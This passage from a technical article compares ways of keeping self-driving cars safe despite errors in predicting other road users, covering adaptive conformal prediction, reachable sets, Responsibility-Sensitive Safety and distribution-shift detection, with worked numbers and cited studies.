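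Adding a safety margin can itself change the distribution of prediction errors. Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that engineers collect calibration data while the vehicle drives without the margin. Once it drives with the margin, other road users respond to its new behaviour, and the old errors no longer represent the traffic. Binny and Dixit propose collecting new errors with the margin in place, recalibrating, and repeating. They prove that this process converges if each change in the margin affects traffic weakly enough that the next change in the margin is smaller. In simulations with two and three road users, the method raised the success rate by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The proof doesn't cover drivers who respond strongly, for example by cutting into every gap the vehicle opens.

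### Raising the target after each miss

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the requirement that new cases resemble old ones. It changes the target failure rate as the vehicle drives:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the target failure rate, $\delta_t$ is the rate used at step $t$, and $e_t$ is 1 if the last region missed and 0 otherwise. The learning rate $\gamma$ sets how fast $\delta_t$ changes.

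Suppose $\delta$ is 10%, $\gamma$ is 0.05, and the program has stored 99 past errors. After one miss, $\delta_t$ drops from 10% to 5.5%, and the radius becomes the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. A second miss in a row lowers $\delta_t$ to 1%, so the radius becomes the largest stored error. After a third, no past error is large enough, and the region is infinite. Each success raises $\delta_t$ by half a percentage point, so nine successes undo one miss.

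The long-run guarantee holds whatever the other drivers do. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) states it as a bound on the gap between the actual miss rate over $T$ steps and the target:

$$|M_T-\delta|\le\frac1T\left(1+\frac{m}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $M_T$ is the actual miss rate, and $m$ is the larger of $\delta_1$ and $1-\delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is the failure rate used at the start. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is $19/T$. At ten forecasts a second, a car that stays in view for ten seconds gives 100 steps, and the bound allows a miss rate of up to 29%. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 1,900 steps, or a little over three minutes. The guarantee is therefore useful over a vehicle's whole drive but nearly useless for one encounter. It would also still hold if all the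 misses involved the same few dangerous drivers.

The method can offer such a strong guarantee because it may return an infinite region, which leaves a planner no option except to stop. *Safety Monitoring* expects such excessive caution on unfamiliar data and proposes retraining the predictor on its largest errors to limit it. Dixit and colleagues prove the guarantee only for forecasts one step ahead. For longer forecasts, their rule uses the error of a forecast made that many steps earlier, so the region for three seconds ahead adjusts three seconds late. They tested the method on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee, which doesn't respond to the drone as a driver would.

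### Everywhere a car could go

Worst-case methods use no record of past behaviour. A reachable set contains every position that a car could occupy at a given time under stated physical limits, and the planner avoids all of it. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², then under full braking it stops after 6.25 metres. Under full acceleration, it covers 10 × 2 + ½ × 8 × 2² = 36 metres in two seconds. The table also shows the set if the driver accelerates at no more than 3 m/s² and obeys a limit of 50 km/h:

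| Time | Nearest position | Farthest, at 8 m/s² | Farthest, at 3 m/s² within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6.0 m | 14 m | 11.5 m |
| 2 s | 6.25 m | 36 m | 25 m |
| 3 s | 6.25 m | 66 m | 39 m |

If the planner keeps the vehicle out of the set of positions another car could physically reach, the vehicle is safe from that car, provided the physical limits are right and the sensors have measured the car correctly. The calculation uses no forecast of what the driver will do, so this holds whether the driver is cautious, changes plans midway, or comes from another city.

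The set soon covers the road. It is 60 metres long after three seconds, and if the car can also swerve at 4 m/s², it extends 8 metres to each side after two seconds. The set of the car waiting at the side road enters the main lane almost at once, so a planner that avoids the set must always be able to stop before the junction. With the half-second delay and braking of 4 m/s² from the earlier stopping example, the vehicle can stop within 5 metres only if it is travelling at about 17 km/h or less. It would have to slow to that speed at every side road with a car in it.

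Engineers shrink the set by adding assumptions, as in the right-hand column, but each assumption excludes some things that real drivers do. The Prius that hit a Cruise car in San Francisco was speeding and went straight from a turning lane. A set that assumed drivers obey traffic rules would have left out its path, although a set based on the Prius's physical limits would have included it.

Researchers have also combined the two approaches. Chang and Ahmed cite several recent studies that use conformal calibration to enlarge a learned predictor's output into a reachable set, which the planner then avoids. This set is smaller than one based on physical limits, but the guarantee again holds only on average and depends on the calibration data.

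### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules published in 2017 by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Under RSS, a vehicle has to be safe only against reasonable behaviour by other road users. It should not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly. It should treat right of way as given by others, not taken, be careful where its view is limited, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. If everyone followed these rules, no collisions would occur. A vehicle that follows them when others do not can still be in a collision, but should never cause one.

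The first rule gives a minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$. The front car travels at $v_f$ and may brake at up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\max}$ during the response time $\rho$, then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. If both cars travel at 18 m/s (about 40 mph), with $\rho$ at 0.5 seconds, $a_{\max}$ at 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ at 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ at 8 m/s², the required distance is 34 metres, a time gap of 1.9 seconds. Raising only $b_{\min}$ to 6 m/s² cuts it to 19 metres.

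The guarantee therefore depends on these four numbers being right. If the front car runs into a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once, far faster than braking at 8 m/s² would stop it. With a gap of 34 metres, a rear car that brakes at only 4 m/s² would hit it at about 46 km/h. A larger $b_{\max}$ protects against more such cases, but the longer gap makes other drivers more likely to cut in. In the recordings of Alhuraish and colleagues, drivers moved in ahead of a Waymo car with a median gap of 7.6 metres. Each such cut-in leaves the vehicle with less than its minimum distance, and it must brake to restore the gap.

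RSS resolves the side-road problem by assigning responsibility. The driver in the side road must give way, so the vehicle may pass at normal speed, though it must still brake if the other car pulls out and braking can prevent a crash. This keeps traffic moving, but it depends on a forecast that the other driver will obey the rule. That forecast is right for a cautious driver but wrong every time for one who always takes the gap, and the passengers can be hurt even if their vehicle isn't at fault. Physical reachable sets give stronger protection than RSS but are less practical, and both differences come from the assumptions RSS makes about how people drive.

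### An alarm for unfamiliar motion

A detector of distribution shift scores how unlike the training data the current scene is, and it doesn't set the size of the margin. The predictor's error is the obvious score, but the vehicle needs the score before the true future is known. To get around this, De Vita and colleagues (2026) split the observed track into two halves and train a small extra network to forecast the second half, which is already known, from the first. The original predictor stays frozen, so its forecasts don't change.

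On the road, the program runs this exercise on each track and compares the result with what the car did. It then calculates the gradient, which measures how steeply the error changes with the inputs to the extra network's last layer, and uses the gradient's length as the score. When De Vita and colleagues used the error itself as the score, it separated familiar from unfamiliar scenes no better than guessing, at 51%. One likely reason is that a large error can mean either that a scene is new or just that it is hard.

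These percentages are the chance that a random unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers tested three kinds of unfamiliarity:

| Data | What was unfamiliar | Gradient score | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | New cities, rain and snow | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Argoverse 1 | Right turns, removed from training | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Argoverse 1 | Left turns, removed from training | 70.3% | 55.2% |
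| Argoverse 1 | High speeds, removed from training | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Highway simulator, intersection | Drives that end in a collision | 96.1% | 67.9% |
| Highway simulator, roundabout | Drives that end in a collision | 95.8% | 91.1% |

A score of 71% is too low for an alarm that triggers braking. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm that caught 90% of unfamiliar scenes would also go off in about 69% of familiar ones. At 96%, false alarms would fall to about 11%, but the scores above 95% come from a simple simulator, tested on 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 collisions. Collisions are so rare on real roads that nearly all alarms there would be false even at 96%.

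The direction of the score is also unreliable. On Argoverse, unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern the method relies on. De Vita and colleagues suspect that removing so many tracks from the training data kept the network from training properly. A threshold that flags only large gradients would miss these cases, so the Argoverse figures presumably depend on knowing whether high or low scores indicate unfamiliar cases.

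The detector also misses some kinds of shift because it scores only its input, the observed track, and responds when the motion in it is unusual. If drivers in a new city creep forward exactly as drivers in the training data do, but then go where those drivers would have waited, the observed track is familiar and the detector raises no alarm.

### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

The vehicle can slow down to give itself more time to correct the forecast. In the earlier example of a car that blocks the lane 60 metres ahead, a vehicle at 25 mph could tolerate a wrong forecast for about three seconds longer than one at 40 mph. But slowing gently from 40 to 25 mph, at 1.5 m/s², takes 4.5 seconds and 65 metres. In the simulator, De Vita and colleagues took the score one second before impact, when a vehicle at 40 mph is 18 metres away and an alarm can only trigger emergency braking.

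A planner can also widen its margins. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a robot planner that does this automatically. It runs a statistical test of whether new errors still resemble the calibration errors. When the test rejects this, the planner replaces its fixed margin with one that grows after each miss and shrinks slowly after each success. Because the test uses the predictor's own errors, it can detect a change in how people respond, which a score based on the track cannot, but only after enough errors have built up.

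Switching to a simpler model is attractive because simple models depend less on patterns learned from training data. Rule-based models held up better than learned ones on Bahari and colleagues' bent roads and in Hagedorn and colleagues' hardest scenes. But Navarro and colleagues' simple baseline, though stable, had errors of about 11 metres. A simpler model is safer only if the planner also slows down and allows for its larger errors. Navarro and colleagues cite CarNovel as one attempt to make the car's driving respond to a warning. In that earlier work, the planner uses its own uncertainty to detect unfamiliar scenes and then recovers. De Vita and colleagues used their score only to monitor the simulated car, so their results do not show whether acting on the warning would have prevented the collisions.

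### How each method handles the four difficulties

| | Conformal margin | Worst-case set or RSS | Shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneity | Covers the mix of drivers, but can leave out a rare type every time | Covers every driver within the assumed limits | Flags unusual motion, but not unusual intentions |
| Time variation | Fixed version averages over it; adaptive version reacts after a miss | Covers any change of mind within the limits | Flags a change only once the track shows it |
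| Stochasticity | Covers chance outcomes at the chosen rate | Covers all outcomes, likely or not | No alarm for a familiar situation that could go either way |
| Distribution shift | Fixed version loses its guarantee; adaptive version recovers over minutes | Holds unless local drivers break the assumed limits | Flags new situations, but not new responses to old ones |

Worst-case sets have the strongest entries in the table, but they also reduce the vehicle's progress the most. In practice a vehicle needs a mixture of methods, for example an RSS distance that always applies, an added conformal margin based on local data, and slower driving after an alarm or in places mapped as known weak spots. The tests described here examine these methods separately, mostly on recordings or in small simulations. They do not measure how much caution the combination would add, or whether one margin would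 make another redundant.

Conformal margins also make it harder to justify updating a predictor while the vehicle is driving. Chang and Ahmed's guarantee requires engineers to fix the whole procedure, from forecast to chosen path, before calibration and then use it unchanged. A frozen predictor already meets that condition. A predictor that updates its weights may make errors that the calibration list doesn't represent, so its margin is valid only if engineers calibrate the update rule along with everything else, over complete drives. Each drive then counts as one case, so guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10% takes at least nine drives, and guaranteeing at most one in a thousand takes at least 999.
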